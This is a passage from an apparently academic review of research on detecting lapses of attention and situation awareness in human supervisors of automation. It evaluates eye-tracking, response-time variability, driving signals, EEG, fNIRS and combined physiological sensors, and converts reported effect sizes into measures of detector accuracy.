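In *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, Ficarella, Maille and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effects of having nothing to do from those of a long session. Twelve people watched a simplified aircraft display showing altitude, speed, heading and flap position. The values drifted slightly all the time, and occasionally the autopilot changed one of them substantially for three seconds. The autopilot was correct if this change went in the same direction as the last one, even if the last one had involved a different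 value, and participants had to judge whether it was. For example, if altitude had gone up, the autopilot was correct to raise speed next and wrong to lower it.

The wait between changes varied from 8 to 92 seconds, with short waits the most common. The task lasted about 90 minutes, with a break in the middle. Ficarella and colleagues measured the eyes during the four seconds before each change, when only the slight drift was visible. Their published estimates imply roughly these differences:

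| Measure | Longest wait compared with shortest | End of session compared with start |
|---|---|---|
| Response time | 0.24 s slower | No clear change |
| Number of saccades | 10% fewer | No clear change |
| Number of fixations | 9% fewer | No clear change |
| Total time spent fixating | 3% more | 6% less |
| Number of blinks | 17% fewer | 64% more |
| Length of blinks | No clear change | 22% longer |
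| Eyelid opening | No clear change | 2% narrower |

After long waits, people made fewer and longer fixations, which suggests that they were searching the display less. Later in the session, they blinked more often and for longer. They also spent less time fixating, though the extra blinking may account for some of this. Eyelid opening also appeared to change, but this result became uncertain when the analysis allowed the change to vary from person to person.

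Ficarella and colleagues interpret the first pattern as disengagement and the second as declining vigilance, but they did not ask people what they were thinking about. Participants may have responded more slowly after a long wait because they were less ready to press a key or needed longer to recall the previous change. Their accuracy averaged 90 percent and did not clearly fall as waits grew longer, so most of those who responded still remembered the direction of the last change, the only past information they needed to answer correctly. The analysis left out the changes that drew no response, about 10 percent of the total, when people were most likely to have lost track.

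The evidence for declining vigilance is also mixed, because responses did not slow over the session and, if anything, became slightly faster. Ficarella and colleagues argue that this makes fatigue or boredom an unlikely explanation for the changes in the eyes, but it counts equally against the claim that vigilance declined. The break may have refreshed people, or practice may have offset a decline.

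The two experiments' blink results also conflict. Gouraud and colleagues found more blinks during unrelated thought, whereas Ficarella and colleagues found fewer after long waits, when people's minds should have had the most time to wander. Long waits may not have produced much unrelated thought, or tiredness may have caused some of the extra blinks in the first experiment. An experiment would need to vary the waits and sample people's thoughts to find out.

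Ficarella and colleagues then tested whether eye data could predict a slow response before the change appeared. For each person, they trained a statistical model on 80 percent of the trials to separate slow responses from fast ones, and tested it on the rest. The AUC was 0.54 using data from six to four seconds before the change, 0.58 from four to two seconds before, and 0.57 from the last two seconds. At best, the model classified 56 percent of responses correctly, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Because each model was trained and tested on the same person, the results don't show how well the method would work on someone new.

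### From an average difference to a single moment

An effect size can be converted into an AUC, which makes it easier to see how useful a measure would be in a detector. Suppose the scores for lapses and for attentive periods each follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with the same spread, and the averages are *d* standard deviations apart. If we pick one lapse and one attentive period at random, the difference between their scores will average *d*. Its standard deviation will be √2, because both scores vary. The probability that the lapse has the higher score is therefore:

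AUC = Φ(*d*/√2)

Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution below *x*. Salgado (2018) gives a table of these conversions in *Transforming the area under the normal curve (AUC) into Cohen's d*.

A smaller pupil diameter counts as a higher lapse score. The *d* of 0.30 for pupils gives Φ(0.21), or an AUC of about 0.58. The reported *d* of 0.11 for blinks gives about 0.53, but the formula suits blinks poorly because a ten-second period often contains one blink or none. An AUC of 0.90 would require averages about 1.8 standard deviations apart, six times the difference that Gouraud and colleagues found for pupils.

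A detector based on this difference in pupils, with its alarm threshold halfway between the two averages, would catch 56 percent of the moments of unrelated thought and wrongly flag 44 percent of the attentive ones. A threshold set to catch 80 percent of the moments of unrelated thought would also flag about 71 percent of the attentive ones.

Gouraud and colleagues' volunteers reported unrelated thoughts in about 36 percent of their answers. If we treat all their other answers as attentive, an alarm at the halfway threshold would raise our estimate of the probability of unrelated thought from 36 to only about 42 percent. The supervisor would be even less likely to have lost track of the process if many episodes of unrelated thought did no harm.

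A small difference can still be useful in research, because averages over many moments are less noisy. If someone's state stayed the same for ten 10-second periods, and the noise in each were independent, averaging them would raise *d* from 0.30 to about 0.95 and the AUC to about 0.75. In practice the gain would be smaller, because pupil size changes slowly and neighboring periods resemble each other. The lapse would also have to last 100 seconds, and many are much shorter. Averaging is therefore more useful for comparing two autopilot designs than for warning a supervisor in time.

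### Why studies of pupils disagree

It is uncertain whether tonic pupil size is smaller or larger during unrelated thought. Of the 30 results that Pelagatti and colleagues listed, 13 showed smaller pupils, 7 showed larger pupils and 10 showed no clear difference.

One possible explanation is that attention can fail when people are either too drowsy or too restless. Very small pupils tend to accompany drowsiness and boredom, and very large ones distractibility. Performance is often best in between, so it forms an inverted U when plotted against pupil size. A study of mostly sleepy lapses would find smaller pupils, one of mostly restless lapses would find larger pupils, and one with a mixture might find no difference. If this account is right, a detector needs both an upper and a lower limit for each person, because a single threshold would miss one kind of lapse. The account is hard to test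 with pupil size alone because it is consistent with a change in either direction.

Sleepiness may explain some of the results. In one experiment that Pelagatti and colleagues describe, pupils were smaller during unrelated thought, but the difference was no longer significant once the researchers controlled for how sleepy people said they were. Gouraud and colleagues did not ask about sleepiness, so it could also explain their result.

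The effect also depends on how demanding the task is. In another set of experiments in the review, pupils were smaller during unrelated thought when the task was demanding. When it was less demanding, unrelated thoughts were more common, but pupil size was about the same as during attention. Pupil size may therefore be a poor sign of disengagement during quiet supervision, although Gouraud and colleagues did find smaller pupils in a fairly quiet task.

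Studies also differ in what they count as a lapse. In *Influence of content and intensity of thought on behavioral and pupil changes*, Jubera-García, Gevers and Van Opstal (2019) suggest that earlier work may have lumped together people who were absorbed in other thoughts and people who were just unfocused. In one study, people's pupils were smaller than usual during unrelated thought but larger when something in the room distracted them. A yes-or-no question about being on task would have counted both of these opposite changes as off task.

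The timing of a pupil measurement may matter as much as the type of lapse. Pelagatti, Binda and Vannucci (2018), in *Tracking the Dynamics of Mind Wandering*, showed people irrelevant words during a dull task and later asked what they had been thinking about and what had prompted it. Pupils dilated more after words that had set off unrelated thoughts than after other words with similar emotional content. A follow-up, *A closer look at the timecourse of mind wandering* (2020), also found that pupils dilated before people reported unrelated thoughts. A person's pupils could therefore widen as a thought begins and still be smaller than usual over a longer period. Researchers can measure this widening only if they know roughly when the thought began, and a detector in a control room would not have that information.

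Light is a bigger problem outside the laboratory, where it is harder to keep steady. Drivers pass through tunnels, and pilots fly in and out of cloud. A change in brightness can alter pupil size by several millimeters, while the difference Gouraud and colleagues found was 0.18 millimeters.

Workload also affects the eyes. In a simulation of air traffic control, *Eye-tracking metrics for estimating workload and characterizing errors in conflict detection* (2025) found that as traffic increased, controllers' pupils grew by about 1 percent and they blinked less often and for shorter periods. When traffic decreases, their pupils should shrink and they should blink more, much as they might during a lapse of attention. A detector that ignored workload could therefore raise false alarms whenever traffic was light.

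### Why fixations and blinks are no simpler

Researchers often say that people make fewer and longer fixations when their minds wander. Faber, Krasich and colleagues (2020), in *The Eye–Mind Wandering Link*, tested whether this holds across tasks. They tracked the eyes of 132 young adults during seven short tasks and asked them at intervals whether their minds had wandered.

People made fewer fixations during unrelated thought when they were reading, looking at pictures of scenes or studying illustrated text, all of which require the eyes to move around the display. The largest difference, for illustrated text, was 0.58 standard deviations, which corresponds to an AUC of about 0.66. When people listened to an audiobook or watched for targets in the center of the screen, their fixations became shorter but did not change in number. During a film, no single measure changed significantly, perhaps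 because filmmakers are good at directing where viewers look.

These findings may explain why the two supervision experiments had different results. Ficarella and colleagues' participants had to check four values around the display, and their fixations became fewer and longer after long waits. Gouraud and colleagues' volunteers watched an aircraft that stayed in the center of the screen, and their fixations did not change significantly. A detector tuned for one display might therefore fail on another, even with the same supervisor.

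Studies of reading are no more consistent with one another than studies of different tasks. *Eye-movement markers of mind wandering during reading* (Mézière, Hautala and colleagues, 2025) combined 16 datasets in a meta-analysis of 11 measures. Only two differed significantly during mind wandering, when readers skipped more words (*d* = 0.24) and made fewer fixations on each word (*d* = 0.90). Fixations were also longer on average (*d* = 0.41), but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from −0.11 to 0.92, so the true difference could be large or nonexistent.

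The *d* of 0.90 is the most impressive figure in this area, but it comes from only four datasets, and their results varied widely. Two of the four came from a study of children in which raters judged whether a child's mind had wandered from the pattern of the child's eye movements, so they are not independent evidence that eye movements reveal unrelated thought. A third dataset counted readers as mind wandering when they overlooked errors in the text. Labels based on eye movements are less of a problem for the skipped-words figure, because only two of its seven datasets came from the study of children.

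For blinks, the combined difference across seven datasets was almost zero (*d* = 0.01, confidence interval −0.21 to 0.23). A 2026 review, *Cognitive state monitoring for neuroadaptive information visualization*, nevertheless describes more frequent blinks as a sign of mind wandering during reading. Individual studies report this, but the meta-analysis gives little reason to expect it in readers generally. Results for video watching are also inconsistent. In *The Brain, Body, and Behavior Dataset (BBBD)* (2026), people blinked more when distracted from educational videos in three experiments (*d* about 0.4 in each), but hardly more in another (*d* = 0.04).

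Mézière and colleagues also looked more closely at 56 people reading a novel in Finnish. Attentive readers were more likely to skip short, common words than long, rare ones. During unrelated thought, word length and frequency had less influence on skipping, and readers were less likely to go back to a long word they had skipped. Their eye movements depended less on what was on the page. The equivalent for a supervisor would be eye movements that depend less on what the process is doing, which a system can detect only if it compares gaze with events.

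## Variability in the timing of responses

The timing of supervisors' button presses and other control actions may reveal a lapse in situation awareness. People who are concentrating on a repetitive task tend to respond at a steady pace. When their attention drifts, they may respond late because they were thinking of something else, or too early because they are acting out of habit. A computer can record these times without using a camera or interrupting the supervisor, but supervision requires few responses that can be timed.

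### Measuring irregularity

Two people can have the same average response time but differ greatly in how steadily they respond:

| | Response times (ms) | Mean | Standard deviation | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 480, 510, 495, 505, 510 | 500 | 12.7 | 0.03 |
| Irregular | 350, 620, 430, 700, 400 | 500 | 151.5 | 0.30 |

The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation divided by the mean. In the steady series, the times differ from the mean by −20, 10, −5, 5 and 10 milliseconds. The squared differences add up to 650. Dividing by four, one fewer than the number of responses, gives 162.5, and the square root of that is the standard deviation, 12.7 milliseconds. Dividing this by the mean of 500 makes it easier to compare fast and slow responders, because slower people's times usually vary more.

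Five responses give only a rough estimate of variability. If response times follow a normal distribution, a standard deviation calculated from five of them is typically off by about a third. Someone whose true coefficient of variation is 0.15 could easily score 0.10 on one set of responses and 0.20 on the next without any change in attention.

### Two laboratory tasks

In the Sustained Attention to Response Task, people press a key for every digit except 3. *Examining the association between vigilance and mind wandering* used an online version in which each digit appeared for a quarter of a second and only 15 of the 310 digits were 3s. Pressing soon becomes a habit, so holding back takes attention. The students rated their attention 15 times, and the researchers calculated the coefficient of variation from the seven key presses before each rating.

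People can slow down in this task to avoid mistakes, so a change in their timing may reflect a change of strategy. The metronome response task avoids this problem because every trial requires the same response. People hear a click every 1.3 seconds and try to press a key at the same moment. They have to anticipate each click, since anyone who waits to hear it will press late. *How few and far between?* explains that a lapse of attention disturbs people's sense of when the next click is due, which makes their timing more variable.

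To score the task, researchers measure how early or late each press was and calculate the variance of these timing errors over five presses in a row. They then take the logarithm of the variance so that a few very erratic stretches do not dominate the results.

### How closely variability follows thoughts

Seli and colleagues introduced the metronome task in *Wandering minds and wavering rhythms* (2013). In two samples, people's timing was more variable in the five presses before they reported unrelated thought than before they reported being on task. This was true whether or not they had noticed their thoughts drifting.

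In a replication with 300 students at three Toronto campuses, the typical standard deviation, converted back from logarithms, was about 57 milliseconds before students said they were completely on task and about 77 milliseconds before they said they were completely and deliberately off task. Scores within each group varied so much that even this difference between the two extremes corresponds to an AUC of only about 0.61. Some of the variation was between students, so a detector adjusted to each person might do somewhat better.

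People noticing their own poor timing could also explain part of the link between variable timing and reports of unrelated thought. In a visual version of the task, delays that participants weren't told about made them more likely to report such thought.

The connection is clearer over a whole session. In the online digit task, the average coefficient of variation rose from about 0.19 before the first rating to 0.28 before the last. Students whose responses became more irregular also tended to report a larger drift in attention (correlation 0.38). Students' overall averages on the two measures were less closely related (0.22). The correlation between variability and accuracy was −0.73, so irregular timing was a much better guide to how well students performed than to what they said they were thinking about.

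Welhaf, Meier and Kane (2025), in *Building a construct-valid battery of performance and self-report indicators*, compared several such measures in 402 students. They also used a reaction task in which students waited between 1 and 10 seconds for a counter to start, then stopped it as fast as they could. The correlations between each student's performance and their rate of unrelated thought in the same task were:

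| Task | Performance measure | Correlation with unrelated thought |
|---|---|---|
| Word version of the digit task | Standard deviation of response times | 0.15 |
| Metronome task | Variability of timing | −0.08 |
| Counter task | Average of the slowest fifth of responses | 0.37 |

The metronome result is surprising because the task was designed to detect unrelated thought. The Toronto replication found a weak positive correlation of 0.19 between people. Some people are better at keeping a beat, and in Toronto those with more experience of music or rhythm games had steadier timing. A single threshold for everyone would therefore flag some attentive people with a poor sense of rhythm.

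When Welhaf and colleagues statistically combined the measures from all their tasks, the correlation between performance and unrelated thought was 0.29. They argue that each kind of measure has its own errors and that what the two have in common is the best indicator of sustained attention. This indicator is useful for comparing people, but it doesn't identify when someone's attention lapses.

The coefficient of variation also ignores the order of responses. The series 480, 490, 500, 510, 520 and 480, 520, 490, 510, 500 have the same coefficient, although responses slow steadily in the first and alternate between slower and faster in the second. Wong, Charles and colleagues (2026), in *Human movement patterns predict task-unrelated thought*, tested whether this order matters. Students tapped at their own pace or to one of three metronomes, and pressed another key whenever they noticed an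 unrelated thought. The researchers calculated the Hurst exponent, which is above 0.5 when long intervals tend to follow long ones, and below 0.5 when long and short intervals tend to alternate.

The amount of variability did not predict unrelated thought, but the order of the variations did. When the exponent was one standard deviation higher, the odds that a student reported an unrelated thought within a 65-second period were about a third lower. This pattern did not appear with a steady metronome, the kind used in earlier studies. The students also worked online, and the researchers discarded nearly half of the metronome sessions because the number of taps differed too much from the number of clicks. The finding needs replication before anyone uses it to build a detector.

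### Lapses that cause errors, and errors that cause lapses

Irregular timing may be only the mildest sign of a lapse. In 2009, Cheyne and colleagues proposed that people doing the digit task can disengage to three degrees. In the mildest state, attention wavers and response times vary, but most responses are correct. In a deeper state, people press out of habit, sometimes before they could have identified the digit. In the deepest, they stop responding. A system that checks only whether someone is pressing a button would miss the first two states.

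In this model, lapses and errors also cause each other. Someone whose thoughts have drifted presses the key when a 3 appears, notices the mistake and starts thinking about it. They are then less attentive to the next few digits.

*Absent without leave; a neuroenergetic theory of mind wandering* reanalyzed the data using a model in which people switch between attentive and inattentive states. The estimated rate of returning to attention was 0.115 after people correctly held back and 0.046 after an error, so recovery took about two and a half times as long after an error. But once they had recovered, people who had made an error were slower to lapse again (0.095, compared with 0.258). An error therefore seems to distract people at first and then make them more careful. These estimates rest on the assumption that every 3 briefly puts people in the inattentive state, whether or not they respond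 correctly.

A supervisor who misses an alarm could dwell on the mistake and miss the next change. Those thoughts would be about the job, so a detector of off-task thoughts might not count them as a lapse. Irregular response times after an error may also result from the error itself, rather than being a sign of the lapse that caused it.

### Fast responses and slow ones

A working detector would have to judge from the last few responses whether someone's attention has lapsed. *Predicting attentional lapses using response time speed in continuous performance tasks* (2024), a review, describes several systems that do this while people work. In one, Franklin and colleagues had people press a key after reading each word of a text. The program prompted them to report their thoughts when their last ten presses were unusually fast or slow, and fast presses predicted thoughts unrelated to the text.

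*Fluctuating Minds* (Henríquez, Chica and colleagues, 2016) found that an abrupt slowing of responses predicted thoughts unrelated to the task in a version of the digit task. McVay and Kane analysed a larger sample of 386 people and found that faster responses predicted errors but did not consistently predict reports of unrelated thoughts.

Whether unrelated thought speeds up or slows down responses may depend on how often people have to respond. Elkelani, Ribeiro-Ali and colleagues (2024), in *Timecourses showing mind wandering and heuristic strategies interact complexly*, had 78 people do the digit task in six blocks and varied the share of digits that required a press from 6 to 100 percent. Unrelated thought sped up responses when people were pressing hastily and slowed them when people were mostly holding back. Supervisors mostly wait, so slow responses are probably the more relevant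 sign for them.

Two experiments by DeBettencourt and colleagues, which the review also describes, come closer to measuring awareness because they tested what people had taken in. In one, people sorted displays of colored shapes by pressing a key. When their last three responses were unusually fast or slow, the program asked them to recall the colors they had just seen. They remembered fewer colors after fast responses than after slow ones. In the other experiment, people were less likely to recognize scenes that had appeared after a run of fast responses. Response timing can therefore indicate reduced perception or memory of a display as well as drifting thoughts. But neither experiment required people to understand or anticipate a process.

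### Detecting unrelated thought from driving

Drivers respond continuously through the wheel and pedals. Zhang and Kumada (2018), in *Automatic detection of mind wandering in a simulated driving task*, tested whether they could use these movements to detect thoughts unrelated to driving in 40 drivers. Each person spent 25 minutes trying to stay 20 meters behind a car that traveled at 80 km/h and braked about once a minute. A tone sounded about once a minute, and drivers pressed a button to say whether their thoughts had been on driving. They reported unrelated thoughts in 498 of 957 answers.

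The researchers recorded steering, pedal use, lane position and distance from the car ahead. They calculated 84 features, such as the average and standard deviation of each signal, from the 5, 10 or 15 seconds before each tone, and another 16 from the whole drive. They then trained models on all but one driver in a group and tested them on the driver left out.

For the 18 drivers who reported unrelated thought either very often or very rarely, the best model classified 70 percent of answers correctly. However, it used only whole-drive features, which are the same for all of a driver's answers. It could therefore distinguish drivers who often reported unrelated thought from those who rarely did, but could not detect when any of them had a lapse. A real system also could not identify these drivers in advance, because the researchers chose them by their answers.

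For the other 22 drivers, the best of 324 models using only the seconds before each tone was correct 56 percent of the time. It detected 59 percent of the reports of unrelated thought, and its other results imply a false-alarm rate of about 46 percent.

Zhang and Kumada also trained separate models for each of these 22 drivers and tested them on that driver's other answers. The best model for each driver was correct 66 percent of the time on average. But they tried 54 versions per driver and had only 24 answers from each. With so few answers, random guessing would often score 10 percentage points above or below chance, so the best of 54 versions could look good by luck. Across all 54 versions, performance was reliably better than chance for only five of the 22 drivers.

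Even this weak signal largely disappears when the car drives itself. The steering and the distance to the car ahead still vary, but the automation controls both, so a detector using these signals would measure how steadily the computer drives. If the automation controls only speed, steering and lane position still provide information about the driver. If it also steers, the signals reflect the driver's own movements again only when the driver takes over, which is too late for a warning.

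### Too few responses to measure

Supervisors of other automated systems also produce few responses for a detector to measure. In the metronome task, five presses take 6.5 seconds. In Gouraud and colleagues' experiment with a reliable and an unreliable autopilot, volunteers had 134 maneuvers to acknowledge in about 50 minutes. At that rate, collecting seven response times would take more than two and a half minutes, and a short lapse would be over by then. Estimating the standard deviation to within about 10 percent would take around 50 responses, or 19 minutes.

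A supervisor's response times would also vary for reasons other than attention. The supervisor might acknowledge a simple message in one second and spend four seconds checking a complicated one. People tend to respond more slowly after a long wait, as Ficarella and colleagues found, so irregularly spaced events would produce irregular response times even if the supervisor's attention never changed.

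### Making supervisors respond more often

An obvious remedy is to require more responses, for example by making supervisors acknowledge what the automation does. Gouraud and colleagues' volunteers missed only one or two of the 134 acknowledgements per session on average, yet they reported unrelated thought in about 36 percent of their answers. If acknowledgements were required as often during unrelated thought as at other times, about 48 fell during unrelated thought. Even if every miss was among those 48, the volunteers still made about 96 percent of them. Missed acknowledgements would therefore be a very poor way to detect unrelated thought.

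The volunteers' response times might have been more informative, but the published analysis covered only whether they acknowledged each maneuver in time. Even a prompt acknowledgement does not prove that someone checked the maneuver. The volunteers corrected most of the autopilot's mistakes, so they had not simply stopped following the aircraft.

Many trains have a vigilance device that requires the driver to press a button or pedal at intervals. If the driver does not, the device typically gives a warning and then applies the brakes. On many trains, using the ordinary controls also resets the timer. The device can stop a train whose driver has collapsed, but a driver can press a pedal without knowing what the last signal showed. In Cheyne and colleagues' terms, the device detects only the state in which people stop responding. It may not even provide useful response times, because a driver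 can press before the warning appears.

The digit task shows how easily pressing becomes automatic. Elkelani and colleagues' participants missed only 31 of 3,843 required presses, although they reported unrelated thought in about a third of the blocks. They were much more likely to press by mistake, doing so 255 of the 3,533 times they should have held back. The miss rate for required presses was 5.6 percentage points higher in blocks where only 6 percent of digits required a press than in blocks where 87 percent did. Designers therefore have to balance frequent requests, which encourage automatic responses, against rare ones, which provide too little data.

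Answering frequent requests also takes effort. Collecting seven responses every 30 seconds would mean 840 an hour. Even in a metronome task of only about 15 minutes, Welhaf and colleagues excluded 24 students for missing more than 10 percent of the clicks. The Toronto students found the task more boring and tiring than they had expected, though less effortful. Extra responses could also interfere with monitoring, since other duties made Casner and Schooler's pilots miss more callouts.

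Test events are harder to answer by habit. At some airports, software inserts images of guns, knives or bombs into X-ray images of real bags. Screeners press a button when they see a threat, and the software then tells them whether it was a test. Pressing for every bag would produce many false alarms, so screeners have to look for the threat to do well. Unlike a vigilance device, these tests check whether screeners noticed something relevant to their job.

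The results are more useful for assessing a screener over weeks than for detecting a lapse. If a screener saw 10 test images in an hour and caught 8, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true detection rate would be about 49 to 94 percent. More frequent tests would narrow this range but also make threats seem more common than they are, which could lead screeners to search more carefully than they would without the tests.

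An equivalent test for supervisors of automation would be to have the system make a deliberate mistake. Gouraud and colleagues' experiment gives some idea of the drawbacks, because the researchers planned the autopilot's errors in advance. Volunteers rated the mental demand at 1.88 out of 5 with the unreliable autopilot and 1.66 with the reliable one. The unreliable autopilot's errors also reduced trust. Deliberate errors could do the same, although telling people afterwards that an error was a test might prevent this.

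A well-chosen test could reveal misunderstandings that other measures miss, as the wrong autopilot mode did in the 747 simulator. In a real aircraft, however, a pilot might respond to a false fault with a dangerous maneuver or dismiss a real fault as another test.

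## Brain activity and other body signals

Sensors on the body can record a supervisor's brain activity, heartbeat and breathing even during quiet stretches, when there are few response times to measure. Brain signals may also reveal perceptual decoupling more directly than behavior does, because they can show how strongly the brain responds to a sight or sound.

### What EEG and fNIRS record

Electroencephalography (EEG) uses electrodes on the scalp to record the small voltages that arise when many brain cells are active together. Software splits the signal into frequency bands and calculates its strength, or power, in each. The bands most relevant to attention are theta (about 4 to 8 cycles per second), alpha (8 to 13) and beta (13 to 30).

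Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) shines light through the scalp. Blood absorbs this light differently depending on how much oxygen it carries, so fNIRS can estimate changes in blood oxygen near the brain's surface. Active regions receive more oxygenated blood, but this increase takes several seconds. fNIRS is therefore slower than EEG, though it locates activity more precisely.

Alpha power toward the back of the head tends to rise when people attend to something in their minds, and people miss more visual signals when it is high. One explanation is that alpha accompanies reduced processing in visual areas, in which case it should rise during unrelated thought. But it also rises when people hold information in memory for a task. A supervisor mentally calculating how long the fuel will last might therefore show much the same alpha power as one planning a vacation.

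The engagement index combines the three bands:

engagement index = beta power / (alpha power + theta power)

The index is beta divided by the sum of alpha and theta. If beta is 5 and alpha and theta are both 10, the index is 0.25, and if alpha then rises to 15, it falls to 0.20. Pope, Bogart and Bartolome (1995) chose this formula by using several candidate indices to control when an automated system switched modes. A good index should become stable when the switching counteracts changes in engagement and unstable when the switching amplifies them. This formula came closest to that pattern, but the test did not measure what people knew about the system.

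### EEG during unrelated thought

In *Detecting and Quantifying Mind Wandering during Simulated Driving* (Baldwin, Roberts and colleagues, 2017), nine people drove the same simulated highway twice a day for five days. Each drive took about 20 minutes, and between drives they did the digit task, which was meant to imitate a tiring day at work. A tone sounded at intervals, and drivers reported whether their thoughts had been on driving. They reported unrelated thoughts in 70 percent of their answers, and in 65 percent of those cases said they had already been aware that their minds were wandering.

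Alpha power was higher in the ten seconds before participants reported unrelated thoughts than before they reported being on task. The published estimates imply a difference of about 0.9 decibels, or a little over 20 percent. However, alpha power also rose by about the same amount between the first day and the fifth, although unrelated thoughts did not become more common. An alarm threshold set on the first day would therefore produce more false alarms by the fifth.

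The drivers' brains also responded less strongly to the tone itself when their minds wandered. Yet they steered more smoothly at those times, with fewer corrections and less movement within the lane. A system that looked for erratic steering would have rated them as more attentive. The highway had no other traffic and little scenery, so drivers had little to lose track of, and the researchers did not test what the drivers knew about the road.

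Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2021), in *Mind Wandering Influences EEG Signal in Complex Multimodal Environments*, looked for similar changes in people supervising automation. Volunteers watched an automated drone avoid obstacles for 55 minutes and pressed a key whenever they heard a beep. Thought probes followed about a third of the beeps. The analysis covered 15 people, who reported unrelated thoughts in about 37 percent of their answers to the probes.

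Alpha power was higher before reports of unrelated thought than before reports of attention to the task (*d* = 0.27). The brain's early response to the beeps, which peaks within about a fifth of a second, was smaller before reports of unrelated thought (*d* = 0.36). These effects correspond to AUCs of roughly 0.58 and 0.60, about as good as pupil size, which can be measured with only a camera.

The volunteers pressed the key just as quickly during unrelated thought and missed very few beeps. Their brains may have processed the sounds less fully, but enough information got through for a simple response. The experiment cannot show whether they also kept track of the drone, because it did not include factual questions and the autopilot made only two errors.

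The researchers also played a background noise whose volume pulsed 40 times a second, hoping to measure attention continuously. The brain produces a matching rhythm, which they expected to weaken during unrelated thought. The rhythm was visible in the recordings but did not change significantly. A detector based on responses to beeps would get new information only when a beep sounded, every 20 to 40 seconds in this experiment.

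### Testing brain signals against SAGAT

*Physiological measurement of situation awareness* (Festa, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used SAGAT rather than thought probes, so its labels were based on what people knew. Participants worked on the Multi-Attribute Task Battery, a NASA simulation that combines several cockpit tasks, at three difficulty levels. In a fourth condition, they monitored automation. The researchers analyzed EEG from 29 people and fNIRS from 24, including 18 people who provided both.

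The engagement index, measured toward the back of the head, significantly predicted SAGAT scores even after the analysis accounted for workload, task difficulty, performance and differences between people. This is better evidence than a link with thought reports, though statistical significance does not measure how strong a relationship is. The fNIRS measures did not correlate with SAGAT scores, although one predicted how well people performed.

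People who were monitoring automation scored about half as well on SAGAT as when they did the tasks themselves. EEG measures distinguished monitoring from active performance with 76 percent accuracy, but always guessing "active" would be right 75 percent of the time if each of the four conditions supplied the same number of periods.

Even a perfect score on that comparison would not show that EEG can detect a momentary loss of awareness. Suppose people average 80 percent on SAGAT and an index of 0.30 when they are active, and 40 percent and 0.20 when they are monitoring. Across all the data, a higher index goes with greater awareness. But if the index is unrelated to awareness within each condition, it indicates only which job the person is doing, which is information the system already has. A supervisor could lose track of the process midway through a quiet watch without any change in the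 index.

Accounting for task difficulty makes this explanation less likely for the SAGAT result. But before using the index to trigger an alarm, researchers would need to show that its value in the seconds before a freeze predicts whether a particular supervisor has missed a recent change. They would need to compare those seconds with other moments when the same supervisor is doing the same job.

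Results from the same research group also vary from task to task. *EEG and fNIRS are associated with situation awareness (hazard) prediction* (Festa, Bracken and colleagues, 2024) found that both signals were associated with hazard prediction in a driving experiment. *Physiological Measures of Situation Awareness in Emergency Care* (2026) found that neither signal correlated with SAGAT scores in simulated emergency care. SAGAT scores did rise with experience and performance, so the test was detecting real differences. The emergency care experiment measured brain signals at a single location, possibly the wrong one, but a portable device would probably have to make a similar compromise.

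### Combining six sensors

In *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals*, Smith, Endsley and Clark (2025) recorded EEG, fNIRS, eye movements, heart activity, breathing and skin conductance, which increases with sweating. Thirty-one people did a modified version of the same NASA simulation for 24 minutes. They watched gauges, changed radio frequencies, managed fuel and took over with a joystick when the autopilot failed. The simulation froze 12 times, and each time they answered 18 yes-or-no questions, six for each level of awareness.

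The researchers trained models to predict the scores and measured accuracy on data held back from training, using a figure called Q²:

Q² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared differences from the average score)

A perfect model scores 1. A model that does no better than always predicting the average scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. The results were:

| Predicted score | All six sensors in one model | Six single-sensor models combined | EEG alone | Eye-tracking alone | EEG and eye-tracking combined |
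|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| Understanding | 0.00 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Anticipation | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| Total | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.48 |

None of the models the researchers trained on shuffled awareness scores did as well as the real ones, so the signals did contain useful information. But a Q² of 0.36 leaves 64 percent of the variance unexplained, which means the typical error is only about 20 percent smaller (√0.64 = 0.8) than if the model always guessed the average. For the best result, 0.48, the reduction is about 28 percent. The 0.48 is probably somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose EEG and eye-tracking after seeing how each sensor performed on the same data.

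Heart activity, breathing and skin conductance predicted awareness significantly less well than EEG did. These signals mostly reflect stress and arousal, and a calm supervisor may or may not know what the process is doing.

Smith and colleagues used data from every participant in both training and testing, so their models may have learned habits of particular people that would not help with someone new. They did use data from left-out participants to screen out unreliable models, but they did not report accuracy on new people.

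The labels also make the task easier than detecting a lapse. Because a single freeze gives a noisy score, the researchers averaged each score with those from the freezes before and after it. Each label covered about six minutes and included a later score, which a live system would not have. Neighboring labels shared two of their three scores, so a model tested on one label had usually trained on others that overlapped with it. Slow changes in a person's signals could therefore have helped it predict the score. The comparison with shuffled scores cannot rule this out, because shuffling breaks the link between those slow changes and the scores.

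Smith and colleagues conclude that the information "may not yet be useful at an engineering level" for intervening in real time. Their models could help identify long periods of poor awareness in a familiar group, but they provide little evidence that a sensor could detect that a supervisor lost track of the situation 20 seconds ago.

### Confusion with workload and fatigue

EEG alpha power toward the back of the head usually falls as workload rises, but it rises with fatigue and with thoughts unrelated to the task. Hamann and Carstengerdes (2026) warn in *Windows into the mind* that these effects can cancel out, so a pilot who is both overloaded and exhausted might show no change in alpha power.

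The engagement index can hide changes in the same way. Theta power near the front of the head often rises with workload. If theta rises from 10 to 12 while alpha falls from 10 to 8, their sum is still 20, and with beta at 5 the index stays at 0.25.

Hamann and Carstengerdes tried to separate workload from fatigue in two flight-simulator experiments. In one, 35 people did a memory task at four levels of difficulty for about 45 minutes. In the other, people did the task at one moderate level for 90 minutes, so they grew tired while the workload stayed constant. Frontal theta rose in both experiments, so it could not be used to tell workload from fatigue. Combining EEG with fNIRS helped distinguish the four levels of workload, but the fNIRS results did not clearly separate workload from fatigue.

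The engagement index did not respond to workload in these experiments. An awareness detector based on it would therefore raise fewer false alarms when the job became easier. But it is unclear what the index measures. In *Neuroergonomic Attention Assessment in Safety-Critical Tasks* (Bjegojević, Pušica and colleagues, 2024), 60 people responded to changes on a display, sometimes alongside other tasks. The session ended by repeating the easy first block, in which people only had to watch the display. The index was higher in this monotonous last block than in the first, although people rated their own attention lower.

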